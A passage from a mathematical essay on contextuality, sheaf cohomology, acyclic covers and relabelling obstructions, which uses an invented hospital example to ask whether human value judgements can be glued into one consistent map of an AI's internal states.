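States whose probabilities depend on the context can also produce data that look contextual. Abramsky (2014), in *Contextual Semantics*, points out that a source of data that can determine both the questions people ask and the answers can produce any statistics. Suppose that every decision in the hospital has fixed values for A, B and C, and that a clerk sends each panel only the cases in which its two concepts have different values. The panels can then produce the same three tables without any contextuality in the concepts. Before concluding that judgements are contextual, we would need to know that the hospital assigned cases to panels at random.

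### Is the problem in the concepts or in the map?

We can often locate an obstruction without looking at the AI. If the tables of human judgements have no global section, and the selection of cases does not explain this, the obstruction lies in how people apply the concepts. A different AI or better tools for reading its states would not remove it.

If the human tables have a global section, any failure must come from the map or from the model it reads. Suppose an engineer builds one readout for "respectful" using cases that also have verdicts on "protective", and another using cases that also have verdicts on "loyal". The two readouts may return yes equally often and still give different answers for individual states. The engineer can inspect the AI's states, unlike the panels' hidden marks, and so can find the conflicts and correct them.

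However, a global section guarantees only that some set of states would support a good map, not that a particular AI's states do. Suppose the panel always judges that a decision shows either respect or protection but not both, each half the time, and the AI represents all these decisions with the same state. Independent random readouts of the two concepts from that state would match half the time, while the panel's verdicts never match. This model lacks information that the map needs, which is a different problem from a failure to glue.

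Judgements may also fail to reflect the concepts themselves. Someone may believe that every decision is either loyal or disloyal as a matter of fact, and that the panels are making mistakes. This position is coherent, but in the hospital it implies that at least a third of reviews contain a mistake, and we can't tell from the tables which ones. In the table of heads and tails, A and B have fixed values and only C varies with the panel, but we could produce the same frequencies by letting A or B vary instead. A cautious designer could build a map that answers for two of the concepts and returns "depends on the context" for the third, but the judgements would not determine which concept to leave out.

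### Asking about all the concepts at once

In Specker's story, the third box cannot be opened once the other two are open, but we could ask a panel about all three concepts together.

A panel that judges A, B and C together produces a joint table. If the answers stay the same, so that this table restricts to the tables from the smaller panels, it is a global section and there is no obstruction. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) applies a similar argument to data on how people resolve ambiguous language. In those data each context is contained in the next, so the distribution for the largest context is global and contextuality is impossible.

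This option is not always available in quantum physics, and *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* (2025) treats the incompatibility of measurements as a precondition for any non-classical correlations. Standard quantum measurements can't produce Specker's triangle because, as Abramsky and Brandenburger note, if every two of the three measurements can be made together, then so can all three. No such rule applies to panels, since people might be able to answer any two questions together but not all three.

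Sometimes joint judgement is impossible. We cannot observe both what a patient decides after hearing a diagnosis and what the same patient would have decided at that moment without hearing it. A reviewer cannot assess a case while both knowing and not knowing what the family wants. The reviewer could give the uninformed verdict first, but would then have already committed to an answer before giving the informed one. Large sets of concepts also create a practical problem, because even forty yes-or-no concepts have more than a trillion possible combinations of verdicts, far too many to estimate their frequencies directly.

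In other cases, asking about the concepts jointly changes the answers. It would have to in the hospital example, because a panel that judges all three concepts can find at most two unlike pairs per decision. For at least one pair, the frequency of unlike verdicts therefore falls from 100% to two-thirds or less. This change could be easy to miss, because each concept still applies exactly half the time if the six combinations that are neither all yes nor all no are equally likely.

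The joint table now does not match the smaller tables, which still have no global section among themselves. We could build a global map from the joint panel's verdicts, but it would not reproduce the smaller panels' verdicts. We could reasonably prefer this map, since people who consider all three concepts can notice a conflict and think it through. But they may also be adjusting their answers just to look consistent. Whether real judgements change in this way is an empirical question. If they do, which verdicts we should trust is partly a question of values.

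An obstruction may remain even when each panel judges nearly all the concepts. Suppose there are four concepts, and each panel judges three of them. A panel always finds that an odd number of its concepts apply, so there are four possible outcomes: all three apply, or only one of the three does. Each outcome is equally likely. Any two panels share two concepts, and both find each of the four combinations for that pair a quarter of the time, so all the panels' tables agree where they overlap.

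The panel for A, B and C and the panel for A, B and D must both have odd totals, so C and D must have the same value. Similar comparisons show that all four concepts must have the same value, and since an odd number apply in each panel, they must all apply. But each panel finds only one applicable concept in three-quarters of cases, so no joint distribution exists. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) explains that covers of this type, in which people can judge any proper subset of the concepts together but never all of them, were central to the proof of the main theorem about which covers are safe.

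### Why two contexts always glue

Any two compatible tables glue, as the bank's did. For probabilities, *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* gives an explicit formula. Let R be the distribution for one context, S the distribution for the other, and U the distribution that they share on their overlap. For a complete list of verdicts t, define

d(t) = R(t restricted to the first context) × S(t restricted to the second) ÷ U(t restricted to the overlap),

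with d(t) = 0 where U is zero. If we sum over the concepts that appear only in the second context, S adds up to U, the two cancel and R remains. Summing over those that appear only in the first leaves S in the same way.

The hospital's panels on A and B and on B and C overlap in B. The combination in which A and C apply but B does not gets ½ × ½ ÷ ½ = ½, and so does the combination in which only B applies. All the others get 0. This is a valid global section for these two panels, but it conflicts with the third. A and C match in both combinations, while the third panel, which judges A and C together, always finds that they differ.

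Under the formula, concepts that people have not judged together are independent given the verdicts on the overlap. Other joint distributions may also fit the tables, but this one has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In that sense, it adds no correlation that the tables don't require.

### Testing a cover with more than two contexts

We can extend the formula to more contexts by adding them one at a time, provided that each new context's overlap with all the earlier ones combined lies inside a single earlier context. The new table is then compatible with the joint distribution built so far, because both match that earlier context's table on the overlap.

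A cover is acyclic if we can put its contexts in an order that works like this. There is a simple test called Graham's algorithm, which repeats two steps in any order:

- Delete any concept that belongs to only one context.
- Delete any context that is contained in another.

If nothing is left at the end, the cover is acyclic. Suppose the hospital adds three more concepts: honest (D), affordable (E) and lawful (F). Its three panels now judge A, B and D; B, C and E; and A, C and F. The following table shows the test on these panels, first alone and then with a fourth that judges A, B and C. The four-panel cover is an example from Kolaitis (2026), *Semijoins of Annotated Relations*, with the letters changed.

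| Step | Three panels | Four panels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABD, BCE, ACF | ABD, BCE, ACF, ABC |
| Delete D, E and F, which each belong to one panel | AB, BC, AC | AB, BC, AC, ABC |
| Delete panels contained in others | no change | ABC |
| Delete concepts that belong to one panel | no change | nothing left |

The three-panel cover gets stuck at Specker's triangle, so it is cyclic. Adding a panel makes it acyclic. We can start with the table for A, B and C and add the other panels in any order, since each shares two concepts with it. The joint distribution for all six concepts is

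e(ABC) × e(ABD)/e(AB) × e(BCE)/e(BC) × e(ACF)/e(AC),

where e(AB) is the distribution that the tables share on A and B, and similarly for the others. So the hospital doesn't need a panel that judges all six concepts. A panel for the three that connect the others is enough, provided that its verdicts agree with theirs.

The first two panels alone give a joint distribution that includes A and C, although neither panel judged those two concepts together. The third panel did, and its frequencies may contradict that distribution.

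### Vorob'ev's theorem and the database parallel

Nikolai Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that every compatible family of probability distributions on a cover has a global section if and only if the cover is acyclic. His problem came from the theory of games with coalitions. Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin, David Maier and Mihalis Yannakakis proved the equivalent result for databases in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's. They showed that tables that agree in pairs always come from one universal table if and only if the database's set of tables is acyclic.

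In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Albert Atserias and Phokion Kolaitis combined the two. They proved the theorem for weights from any positive semiring, a number system in which non-zero weights never add or multiply to zero. This includes probabilities, counts and records of which combinations occur. It excludes signed weights, which fits the earlier result that signed weights always give a global section. Rui Soares Barbosa had already shown in the sheaf-theoretic setting that acyclic covers always glue. Atserias and Kolaitis adapted a parity argument from logic to show that cyclic covers can fail. Their construction on a ring of four contexts gives the pattern of possible outcomes in the Popescu-Rohrlich box.

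*Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) gives a simpler form of the theorem for physicists. It represents each measurement by a point and draws a line between any two that can be made together. In this version, measurements that can be made together in pairs can all be made together. A global distribution exists for any compatible data if every ring of four or more points has a shortcut across it. Alice and Bob's four measurements form a square without a shortcut, the smallest arrangement that can be contextual under this rule. The hospital can have an obstruction with only three concepts because the rule doesn't hold for its panels.

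A cyclic cover makes an obstruction possible but does not force one. *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that three yes-or-no concepts in a ring cannot all differ from their neighbours. Four concepts can, if they alternate between yes and no.

The semijoin, a database operation, shows how acyclic and cyclic covers differ. It compares two tables and keeps only the rows in one that match at least one row in the other. Kolaitis explains that for an acyclic set of tables, a fixed sequence of semijoins always leaves tables that come from one universal table. No such sequence exists for cyclic sets. In the hospital's original triangle, every row matches a row in each of the other tables, so semijoins delete nothing, even though no row extends to a global assignment.

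The theorem about acyclic covers can fail if the weights in the joint table must obey extra restrictions. Suppose the hospital protects privacy by never publishing a count of 1 or 2. One table divides eight cases into groups of four and four, while another divides the same number into three and five. The tables share no concepts and agree on the total. But a joint table would have to keep the group of three together, since splitting it would require a 1 and a 2. That group would then fall entirely within one of the groups of four, leaving a forbidden count of 1. Kolaitis showed that acyclicity is always necessary for gluing in such restricted number systems, but not always sufficient.

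### Pooling judges and leaving out panels

Vorob'ev's theorem also has a consequence for data that combine several people's judgements. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) adds a second Bob to Alice and Bob's experiment and averages the two Bobs' results. One Bob can make measurement b while the other makes b′. Averaging over both ways of dividing these measurements between them gives a joint distribution for b and b′ with each of Alice's measurements. That leaves two contexts, {a, b, b′} and {a′, b, b′}, so the averaged data always have a global section if the original data obey no-signalling.

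This happens even if Alice and one Bob share a Popescu-Rohrlich box while the other Bob's results are coin tosses. Averaging over the two Bobs reduces each probability of ½ in the box to ⅜ and raises each 0 to ⅛. Eight equally likely global assignments reproduce these averaged probabilities exactly. With three measurements per Bob, two Bobs are no longer enough, because the averaged cover is cyclic again.

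The same calculation applies to interchangeable judges who each answer one of two questions about a case. If a survey reports only the judges' average, its data can have a global section even when one judge's answers, combined with those of a third person in Alice's role, do not. Such a survey would be weak evidence that individual people's concepts fit together.

Engineers who collect human judgements for an AI usually choose which concepts people assess together, so they could avoid obstructions by choosing an acyclic cover. But this may only hide the problem. If the hospital had never set up a panel for respect and loyalty, its other two panels would have given a global section in which those concepts always match, even though the missing panel would have found that they always differ. A map built from the two panels would agree with every judgement collected, but it would be wrong whenever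 the AI had to weigh respect for the patient against loyalty to the family.

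## Computing the cohomological obstruction

A cyclic cover makes an obstruction possible but does not guarantee one, so we have to check the particular data. We could test every global assignment, but their number doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky, Mansfield and Soares Barbosa, 2011) proposes a shortcut that uses only the support of the data, meaning the outcomes that can occur. The method takes a local section over one context, which is a set of concepts or measurements, and measures how it clashes with sections in other contexts. It then uses algebra to check whether any adjustment could remove the clash. If none can, the section does not extend to a global assignment.

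### Adding and subtracting sections

To measure a clash, we need to subtract one section from another, but the sections are rows of a table, and a set of rows has no subtraction. Abramsky and colleagues replace each set of possible sections with the integer combinations of its members, such as 2s − t for sections s and t. Each combination is a list of integers, one for each section, and a negative integer in the list doesn't describe anything that happened. These combinations form an abelian group, so we can add and subtract them, and the order of addition doesn't matter.

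Restriction applies to each term of a combination separately. In the invented hospital, the panel for respect (A) and protection (B) always finds that exactly one applies. Let A₁B₀ mean "A applies and B does not", and A₀B₁ the reverse. The combination 2A₁B₀ − A₀B₁ then restricts to 2A₁ − A₀ on the concept A. Deleting A as well turns both rows into the same empty row, leaving only the total of the coefficients, 2 − 1 = 1. Two combinations that agree on an overlap must therefore have the same total.

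### The nerve, cochains and the first cohomology group

The nerve of a cover records which contexts overlap. It has a point for each context, a line for every two contexts that share a concept, a filled triangle for every three that all share one, and so on. The nerve of the hospital's cover is an empty triangle, because each pair of panels shares a concept but no concept belongs to all three.

A 0-cochain picks one combination of sections for each context. A 1-cochain picks one for each overlap between two contexts, and a 2-cochain does so for each triple overlap. The coboundary map δ turns a 0-cochain c into the 1-cochain of its mismatches:

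(δc)(C, C′) = c(C′) − c(C), with both restricted to C ∩ C′.

All the mismatches are zero exactly when c is a compatible family. For a 1-cochain z, the next coboundary compares three contexts at a time:

(δz)(C, C′, C″) = z(C′, C″) − z(C, C″) + z(C, C′), with all three restricted to C ∩ C′ ∩ C″.

If this is always zero, z is a cocycle. The mismatch from C to C″ is then the sum of the mismatches from C to C′ and from C′ to C″, as we would expect of real differences. If z = δc for some 0-cochain c, it is a coboundary. Every coboundary is a cocycle, because the terms cancel, but some cocycles are not coboundaries. The first Čech cohomology group, H¹, consists of the cocycles, where two count as the same if they differ by a coboundary. A non-zero element of H¹ therefore represents mismatches that add up consistently wherever three contexts meet, but that no choice of local combinations produces.

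### From a local section to its class

Abramsky and colleagues attach an element of such a group to each possible section s in a context C₁:

1. In every other context Cᵢ, choose a possible section sᵢ that agrees with s on the overlap of Cᵢ and C₁. Compatible data always contain one.
2. Compute the mismatches z between the chosen sections on all the overlaps.
3. Ask whether adjustments to the chosen sections can cancel z without changing anything that is visible in C₁.

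Because z is the coboundary of the chosen sections, it is trivial in ordinary cohomology. Relative cohomology allows only combinations that become zero when we restrict them to C₁, so we can no longer remove the clash by changing s, and z may not be a coboundary. The class of z in the relative H¹ is the cohomological obstruction of s, written γ(s).

An equivalent test needs no cohomology groups. Abramsky and colleagues proved that γ(s) = 0 exactly when there is a compatible family of integer combinations, one for each context, whose combination for C₁ is s itself. Subtracting a successful set of adjustments from the chosen sections gives such a family, and subtracting such a family from the chosen sections gives a successful set of adjustments.

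If s extends to a global assignment, the restrictions of that assignment are a family of this kind, so γ(s) = 0. So if the class γ(s) is non-zero, s does not extend. If every possible section has a non-zero class, the data are strongly contextual.

### Specker's triangle in full

In the hospital example, s = A₁B₀ means that the panel for A and B found a decision respectful but not protective. The third concept, C, is loyalty. Each panel always finds exactly one of its two concepts, so the sections matching s are B₀C₁ and A₁C₀. They agree with s on A and B but disagree with each other on C, where the mismatch is C₀ − C₁.

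An adjustment in the panel for B and C has the form xB₀C₁ + yB₁C₀. Since B is visible in the starting context, its restriction to B, xB₀ + yB₁, must be zero, so x and y are both 0. The same argument rules out nonzero adjustments for A and C, so the mismatch cannot be cancelled. The relative H¹ here is a copy of the integers, because the only possible mismatches are multiples of C₀ − C₁. The class of A₁B₀ is 1, and a similar calculation gives −1 for A₀B₁.

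The equivalent test has six unknown coefficients:

| Context | yes–no | no–yes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | x₁ | x₂ |
| B and C | x₃ | x₄ |
| A and C | x₅ | x₆ |

Each overlap gives two equations, one for "yes" and one for "no":

- For A, x₁ = x₅ and x₂ = x₆.
- For B, x₂ = x₃ and x₁ = x₄.
- For C, x₄ = x₆ and x₃ = x₅.

The equations give x₁ = x₄ = x₆ = x₂ = x₃ = x₅, so all six coefficients are equal. But starting from the section A₁B₀ requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which contradicts this equality. The same happens whichever section we start from, so every section has a non-zero class and the data are strongly contextual. The same argument works for the Popescu-Rohrlich box, which has eight coefficients.

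A counting rule extends this result to larger sets of panels. Suppose that each panel always finds exactly one of its concepts, and that overlaps connect all the panels. Abramsky and colleagues showed that in any compatible family that starts from a single section, each concept has the same coefficient in every panel where it appears, and the coefficients in each panel add up to 1. The sum over all panels therefore equals the number of panels. If every concept belongs to an even number of panels, this sum must also be even, so an odd number of panels gives every section a non-zero class. The rule applies to the triangle, which has three panels, and to the 18-vector version of the Kochen-Specker theorem, which has nine contexts.

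### Where the test always works

For some kinds of data, the test never misses an obstruction. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and use arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The hospital's tables then become three equations:

A + B = 1, B + C = 1 and A + C = 1.

Each concept appears twice, so the left sides add up to 0 modulo 2, while the right sides add up to 1. Physicists call this an all-versus-nothing argument. In general, for each context, we collect every linear equation that all its possible sections satisfy. The argument works if the collected equations have no common solution.

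The Peres-Mermin square, which quantum mechanics can produce, is another example. It arranges nine yes-or-no measurements in a three-by-three grid whose rows and columns are the contexts. Each row contains an odd number of yeses and each column an even number, so the total number of yeses in the grid would have to be both odd and even.

*Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* proves that whenever there is an all-versus-nothing argument, every section has a non-zero class. If some class were zero, there would be a compatible family of integer combinations of sections, one for each context, with the coefficients in each combination summing to 1. Multiplying each section's outcomes by its coefficient and adding the results would give a value to each measurement in the context. Because the coefficients sum to 1, these values would satisfy every linear equation that the original sections satisfy.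 Because the family is compatible, each measurement would get the same value in every context that contains it. The values would therefore solve the full set of equations, which has no solution.

The theorem also covers arithmetic modulo 3 and other number systems, and it applied to every quantum example of strong contextuality known in 2015. Some logical paradoxes have the same form. One example is a circle of sentences in which each states that the next is true, except the last, which states that the first is false. The corresponding equations have no solution, but they become solvable if we remove any one sentence.

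The obstruction has to be computed with whole numbers, because it can disappear when fractions are allowed. In the experiment by Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, we start with the case where all three people measure X and get +1. If one person measures X and the others measure Y, the two Y results must then have opposite signs, which can happen in two ways. If we give each way a weight of ½ in all three such contexts, the resulting family is compatible, so a test that allowed fractions would miss the obstruction. With integers the class is non-zero, as Abramsky and colleagues confirmed by computer using arithmetic modulo 2. Working modulo 2 is enough because any integer solution would also be a solution modulo 2.

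### A section that the test misses

Hardy's table shows how the method can fail. Alice and Bob can measure a and b and both get 0, but this outcome extends to no global assignment. Abramsky and colleagues number the table's sections and find the following family, which starts from s₁:

| Context | Combination | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| a with b | s₁ | a=0, b=0 |
| a with b′ | s₆ + s₇ − s₈ | (a=0, b′=1) + (a=1, b′=0) − (a=1, b′=1) |
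| a′ with b | s₁₁ | a′=1, b=0 |
| a′ with b′ | s₁₅ | a′=1, b′=0 |

Every section in the family is possible, and the family is compatible. In the second row, the two terms with a=1 cancel, leaving a=0, which matches the first row. The two terms with b′=1 also cancel, leaving b′=0, which matches the last row. So γ(s₁) = 0 even though s₁ does not extend.

On each measurement separately, s₆ + s₇ − s₈ combines the three allowed outcomes to match the fourth, a=0, b′=0, which Hardy's table does not allow. The proof for all-versus-nothing arguments explains why this is possible. The test always detects linear equations with no common solution, but no linear equation holds for exactly three of the four outcomes of two yes-or-no measurements. This gap is serious for human concepts, because a rule that two concepts never apply together excludes just one of the four outcomes. A non-zero class proves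 an obstruction, but the class can also be zero when an obstruction exists.

Strongly contextual data can also escape detection. Suppose that five panels judge the concepts A, B, C; B, D, E; C, D, E; A, D, F; and A, E, G, and each always finds that exactly one of its concepts applies. If A applied, then B, D and E would not, leaving the second panel with nothing. If A did not apply, then either B or C would, and either choice leaves one of the panels with D and E with nothing. There is therefore no global assignment. Yet we can start with "only A" in the first panel and choose "only E", "only E" and "only A" in the next three. In the last panel, we use

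(only A) + (only E) − (only G).

This combination looks like a decision to which both A and E apply, and it agrees with the other four panels on every overlap. *Towards a complete cohomological invariant for non-locality and contextuality* (Carù, 2018) found that the class vanishes with coefficients modulo 2 for four of the fifteen possible sections in these data.

The example depends on G, which belongs to only one panel, so no other panel constrains it. Abramsky and colleagues therefore conjectured that the test would detect all strong contextuality if the cover were sufficiently symmetric and connected. *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (Carù, 2017) disproved this with an experiment like Alice and Bob's, where each party has two measurements but each measurement has four outcomes. None of the experiment's sections extends to a global assignment, but the class of every section is zero.

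### Changing the coefficients

Negative coefficients cause the failure in Hardy's table, so one possible repair is to forbid them. The combinations then form a semi-module, which has addition but no subtraction. We therefore cannot compute a mismatch as a difference, but we can put the terms with plus signs on one side and those with minus signs on the other, and check whether the two sides are equal.

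Non-negative weights detect the obstruction in Hardy's table. If the first context puts all its weight on a=0, b=0, the usual argument, applied to the weights, shows that the last context must put all its weight on the impossible outcome a′=1, b′=1.

However, the halves in the Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger example are also non-negative, so this version misses an obstruction that integer coefficients detect. Requiring non-negative integers would detect both kinds of obstruction. The coefficients in each context still total 1, so one section has coefficient 1 and the rest have 0. The family is then an ordinary global assignment, and the test is exact. But finding such a family is the original search problem, so the algebra no longer saves any work.

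### Carù's refinements

The class γ(s) belongs to the first cohomology group. To look for the obstructions it misses, Carù extended the construction to the third, fifth and later odd-numbered groups. If a class is zero at one level, it is zero at every later level. For compatible data, all the higher classes are zero, so they detect none of the missed obstructions, although Carù suggests that they might help in studying data with signalling.

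Carù had more success by changing the data before computing the class. In the joint model, each old context becomes a single measurement whose outcomes are its possible sections. Two overlapping old contexts form a new context, whose sections are the pairs of old sections that agree on the overlap. This removes the simplest kind of false combination. Suppose s₁ and s₂ both agree with t₁ on the overlap, and s₂ also agrees with t₂. Then all four sections agree there, so s₁ agrees with t₂. The combination (s₁, t₁) − (s₂, t₁) + (s₂, t₂) behaves like the pair (s₁, t₂), which is possible in the joint model.

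False combinations can still spread over several contexts, so we may have to repeat the construction. For Hardy's table, the class remains zero in the first and second joint models but is non-zero in the third. Carù proved that if n contexts form a single loop, the joint model at step n − 1 detects every section that does not extend. Hardy's table has four contexts and needs three steps, so n − 1 steps are sometimes necessary.

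Achieving this completeness takes a lot of computation. Each section at step n − 1 is a chain of matching sections that covers the whole loop, so computing these sections is close to listing the global assignments. For a loop of 20 yes-or-no concepts, one context at that step can have 2²¹ sections (about two million), twice the number of global assignments. Loops have a much simpler exact test. We start from s, go around the loop one concept at a time, tracking which values are still possible, and check whether we can return to s.

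For other covers, Carù proved that the method works if every section that fails to extend already fails on some loop of contexts. Carù conjectured in 2018 that some joint model is always sufficient. According to Carù, Roumen's cohomology of effect algebras may detect every obstruction, but it is hard to compute for concrete data.

### Cohomological k-consistency

Finding a global assignment is a constraint satisfaction problem, in which variables must be given values that satisfy a list of constraints, each involving only a few of the variables. Ó Conghaile (2022), in *Cohomology in Constraint Satisfaction and Structure Isomorphism*, showed that a solution is a global section of the partial solutions on at most k variables, provided that no constraint involves more than k.

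The k-consistency algorithm, a standard method, starts with all of these partial solutions. If a partial solution covers fewer than k variables and there is another variable it cannot be extended to, the algorithm deletes it and every larger partial solution that contains it. It repeats this until nothing changes. If nothing is left, the problem has no solution. In the hospital example, the algorithm deletes nothing with k = 2, but with k = 3 it deletes every pair of verdicts because none extends to the third concept.

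With k = 3 it also handles Hardy's table. It first deletes b=0, b′=1, which fits no value of a′. It then deletes a=0, b=0, which could only extend to b′=1, even though the cohomology class of that section is zero. But no fixed k is enough for systems of linear equations modulo 2, where cohomology works well.

Ó Conghaile's cohomological k-consistency algorithm combines the two methods. Besides the usual deletions, it removes any partial solution that does not belong to a compatible family of integer combinations of the remaining ones. Ó Conghaile proved that it correctly decides whether a system of linear equations, each with at most k variables, has a solution over any finite ring, such as the integers modulo n.

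The limits of this approach depend on the template, which specifies the allowed values and the kinds of constraint. In 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that every finite template is either tractable, meaning that some algorithm solves all its problems in polynomial time, or NP-complete. Their methods give a separate algorithm for each tractable template, and researchers have been looking for a single simple algorithm that works for all tractable templates.

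*Limitations of Affine Integer Relaxations for Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Lichter and Pago, 2024) rules out four candidate algorithms that rely on integer equations. It gives a tractable template with seven values for which all four accept problems that have no solution. One of the four, CLAP, first removes partial solutions that fail a test with non-negative fractions and then solves the equations in integers, so combining both kinds of coefficient in this way is not enough.

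The construction takes two unsolvable systems of equations, one modulo 2 and one modulo 3, and asks for a solution to at least one of them. The relaxed equations, which allow fractions, have one solution whose denominators are powers of 2 and another whose denominators are powers of 3. In a simple case, the first would contain only multiples of ½ and the second only multiples of ⅓. Adding −2 times the first to 3 times the second gives only whole numbers, and the sum is also a solution because −2 + 3 = 1. The algorithms find this solution and wrongly accept the problem.

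Cohomological k-consistency correctly solves these problems for every k of at least 4. It fixes one partial solution before solving the equations, which in effect restricts it to either the system modulo 2 or the one modulo 3, and solving over the integers reveals the contradiction in each. But Lichter and Pago also found an NP-complete template on which the algorithm fails for every fixed k. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on that template, but their proof does not need that assumption. They left open whether some fixed k works for every tractable template.

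### What the calculation costs

The basic test takes little computation when each context is small. With 20 yes-or-no concepts in a loop and a table for each neighbouring pair, there are 1,048,576 global assignments but at most 80 local sections. Testing the class of one section means solving 40 linear equations over the integers in at most 80 unknowns, and we can repeat this for every section. Computers can solve such systems in polynomial time, so larger covers with small contexts are also manageable. Large contexts are harder, because a single panel that judged all 20 concepts could produce over a million different rows.

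In cohomological k-consistency, the number of partial solutions grows roughly as the number of variables raised to the power k. With 40 yes-or-no concepts and k = 3, there are at most 82,240 partial solutions on one, two or three concepts, compared with more than a trillion global assignments. The algorithm may have to solve a system of equations for each partial solution and repeat the process after every round of deletions.

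The obvious alternative is a constraint solver, which tries a value for one concept, works out the consequences for the others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. We can test whether a section extends by adding it as a constraint. If the solver finishes, its answer is conclusive whether or not the section extends, unlike that of the cohomological test. The solver may take exponential time in the worst case, but it is probably the better first choice for a few dozen concepts. Cohomology is more useful for proving results about a whole class of data, as in all-versus-nothing arguments, or for locating the mismatch.

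Both methods use only which outcomes are possible, which is a weakness with real human judgements. If a careless reviewer in the hospital occasionally marks a decision as both respectful and protective, that row enters the support. Once every combination of verdicts has occurred at least once in every panel, every local section extends to a global assignment and every class is zero, however strongly the frequencies conflict. We could discard rare verdicts as mistakes, but the result may then depend on the threshold. Linear programming avoids this choice by working with the frequencies.

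## Local translations that match only up to relabelling

Local concept maps often come without fixed labels. Suppose an engineer looks for the concept "respectful" in an AI's internal activity without labelled examples. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the activity varies most, but either end of that direction could be the respectful one. A clustering method can sort decisions into three kinds, but their order is arbitrary. Such a map is correct only up to a symmetry, meaning a change of labels that preserves every distinction the map makes. Even when contexts are regions of states, as they are here, local maps that agree only after relabelling may fail to glue into a global map.

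### Translations and loops

Let fᵢ be the map in context i, and let G be the group of possible relabellings. For the sign of a direction, G contains +1 and −1. For the order of three categories, it contains all six permutations. Suppose that wherever contexts i and j overlap, a single relabelling gᵢⱼ turns one map into the other:

fᵢ = gᵢⱼfⱼ.

This gᵢⱼ is the translation from context j to context i, and gⱼᵢ is its inverse. If three contexts share some states, we can translate from k to i directly or through j. The cocycle condition requires both routes to give the same result:

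gᵢⱼgⱼₖ = gᵢₖ.

For signs, a single shared state with a non-zero reading is enough to guarantee this.

Holonomy is the product of the translations around a closed loop of contexts. The cocycle condition makes it trivial (equal to the identity) around any three contexts that all share a state. But if three contexts overlap only in pairs, the condition doesn't constrain the loop, and the holonomy can be any element of G.

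A consistent global labelling exists exactly when we can undo the translations context by context. In other words, there must be a relabelling hᵢ for each context such that, on every overlap,

gᵢⱼ = hᵢhⱼ⁻¹.

Suppose there are relabellings hᵢ such that the translation from fⱼ to fᵢ is hᵢhⱼ⁻¹ on every overlap. If we replace each fᵢ with hᵢ⁻¹fᵢ, the new maps agree exactly on every overlap, so they glue into one global map. Conversely, if every fᵢ is a relabelled copy hᵢf of one global map f, the translations must have this form.

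We look for the hᵢ by starting from one context and working outwards, relabelling each new context to match the one we reached it from. Each overlap we did not use closes a loop, and the labelling is consistent exactly when all these loops have trivial holonomy. If N contexts are connected by E overlaps, there are E − N + 1 such loops.

*What a collective can hold in common* (Salahshour, 2026) uses this count in a theory of animals that each represent the world in private coordinates. Contexts can take the place of the animals. If we chose every translation independently and uniformly from a finite group G, the chance of a consistent labelling would be 1/|G| raised to the number of these loops. With six categories and three contexts in a triangle, it would be 1 in 720. Translations that come from one underlying concept are not random, so this is only a baseline.

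First Čech cohomology, with coefficients in G instead of integer combinations of sections, classifies the ways a labelling can fail. A cocycle is now a set of translations, and two cocycles are equivalent if relabelling the contexts turns one into the other. For signs on a triangle there are eight sets of translations, four with product +1 and four with product −1. Relabelling can turn one set into another exactly when their products are equal, so there are two classes.

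Carù gives an equivalent description for commutative groups in terms of torsors. A torsor is a set in which exactly one group element takes any member to any other, but no member is the default. For example, the two ways to label a direction form a torsor. Even if we can match up the labels on every overlap, there may be no way to choose one label per context that respects all the matches. The class is non-trivial exactly when no such choice exists.

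### A triangle with one flip

Suppose the engineer finds a direction for "respectful" in each of three regions of states: hospitals (1), care homes (2) and family homes (3). Each pair of regions shares some decisions, such as a transfer from a hospital to a care home, but no decision belongs to all three. On the overlaps, the readings for hospitals and care homes have the same sign, and so do those for care homes and family homes, but the readings for family homes and hospitals have opposite signs. If we write +1 for the same sign and −1 for opposite signs, the product over the three overlaps is (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1.

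Reversing the labels in one region flips the sign of two translations, so the product remains −1. If we used labelled examples to determine which end was respectful in each region, the readings from at least one pair of regions would conflict where the regions overlap. The product therefore shows, without any labelled examples, that the three directions cannot all be correct readings of one yes-or-no concept.

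The sheaf Laplacian measures how much the local labels disagree. We assign each region a number xᵢ, whose sign chooses the label and whose size is the weight we put on it. The total disagreement is the sum of (xᵢ − gᵢⱼxⱼ)² over the three overlaps, and the sheaf Laplacian is the symmetric matrix L for which this sum equals xᵀLx. Equivalently, L = δᵀδ, where the coboundary map δ sends x to the list of mismatches xᵢ − gᵢⱼxⱼ.

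| Region | Row of L without the flip | Row of L with the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, 1 |
| Care homes | −1, 2, −1 | −1, 2, −1 |
| Family homes | −1, −1, 2 | 1, −1, 2 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. Without the flip, L sends (1, 1, 1) to zero and multiplies any list that adds up to zero by 3, so the eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. With the flip, L leaves (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) unchanged and multiplies (1, −1, 1) by 4, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 4.

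The smallest eigenvalue is the least possible disagreement when the squares of the xᵢ add up to 1. For signs on connected contexts, it is zero exactly when a consistent labelling exists, so it measures how far the data are from having a consistent labelling. With the flip it is 1, and one way to achieve this is (1, 1, 0), which labels hospitals and care homes but leaves family homes unlabelled. If every region must have a full label, at least one overlap is wrong and the disagreement is at least 4/3. Ayzenberg and colleagues describe a related process, sheaf diffusion, which reduces the disagreement step by step. It brings the three numbers to a shared value when there is no flip, but shrinks them all to zero when there is one.

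This eigenvalue also depends on the length of the loop. For n contexts in a ring with product −1, Salahshour's formula gives a smallest eigenvalue of 2(1 − cos(π/n)). That is 1 for three contexts and about 0.07 for twelve, although neither ring has a consistent labelling. A long loop can spread the mismatch over many overlaps, so a small eigenvalue does not mean the obstruction is nearly absent.

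### When the order of relabellings matters

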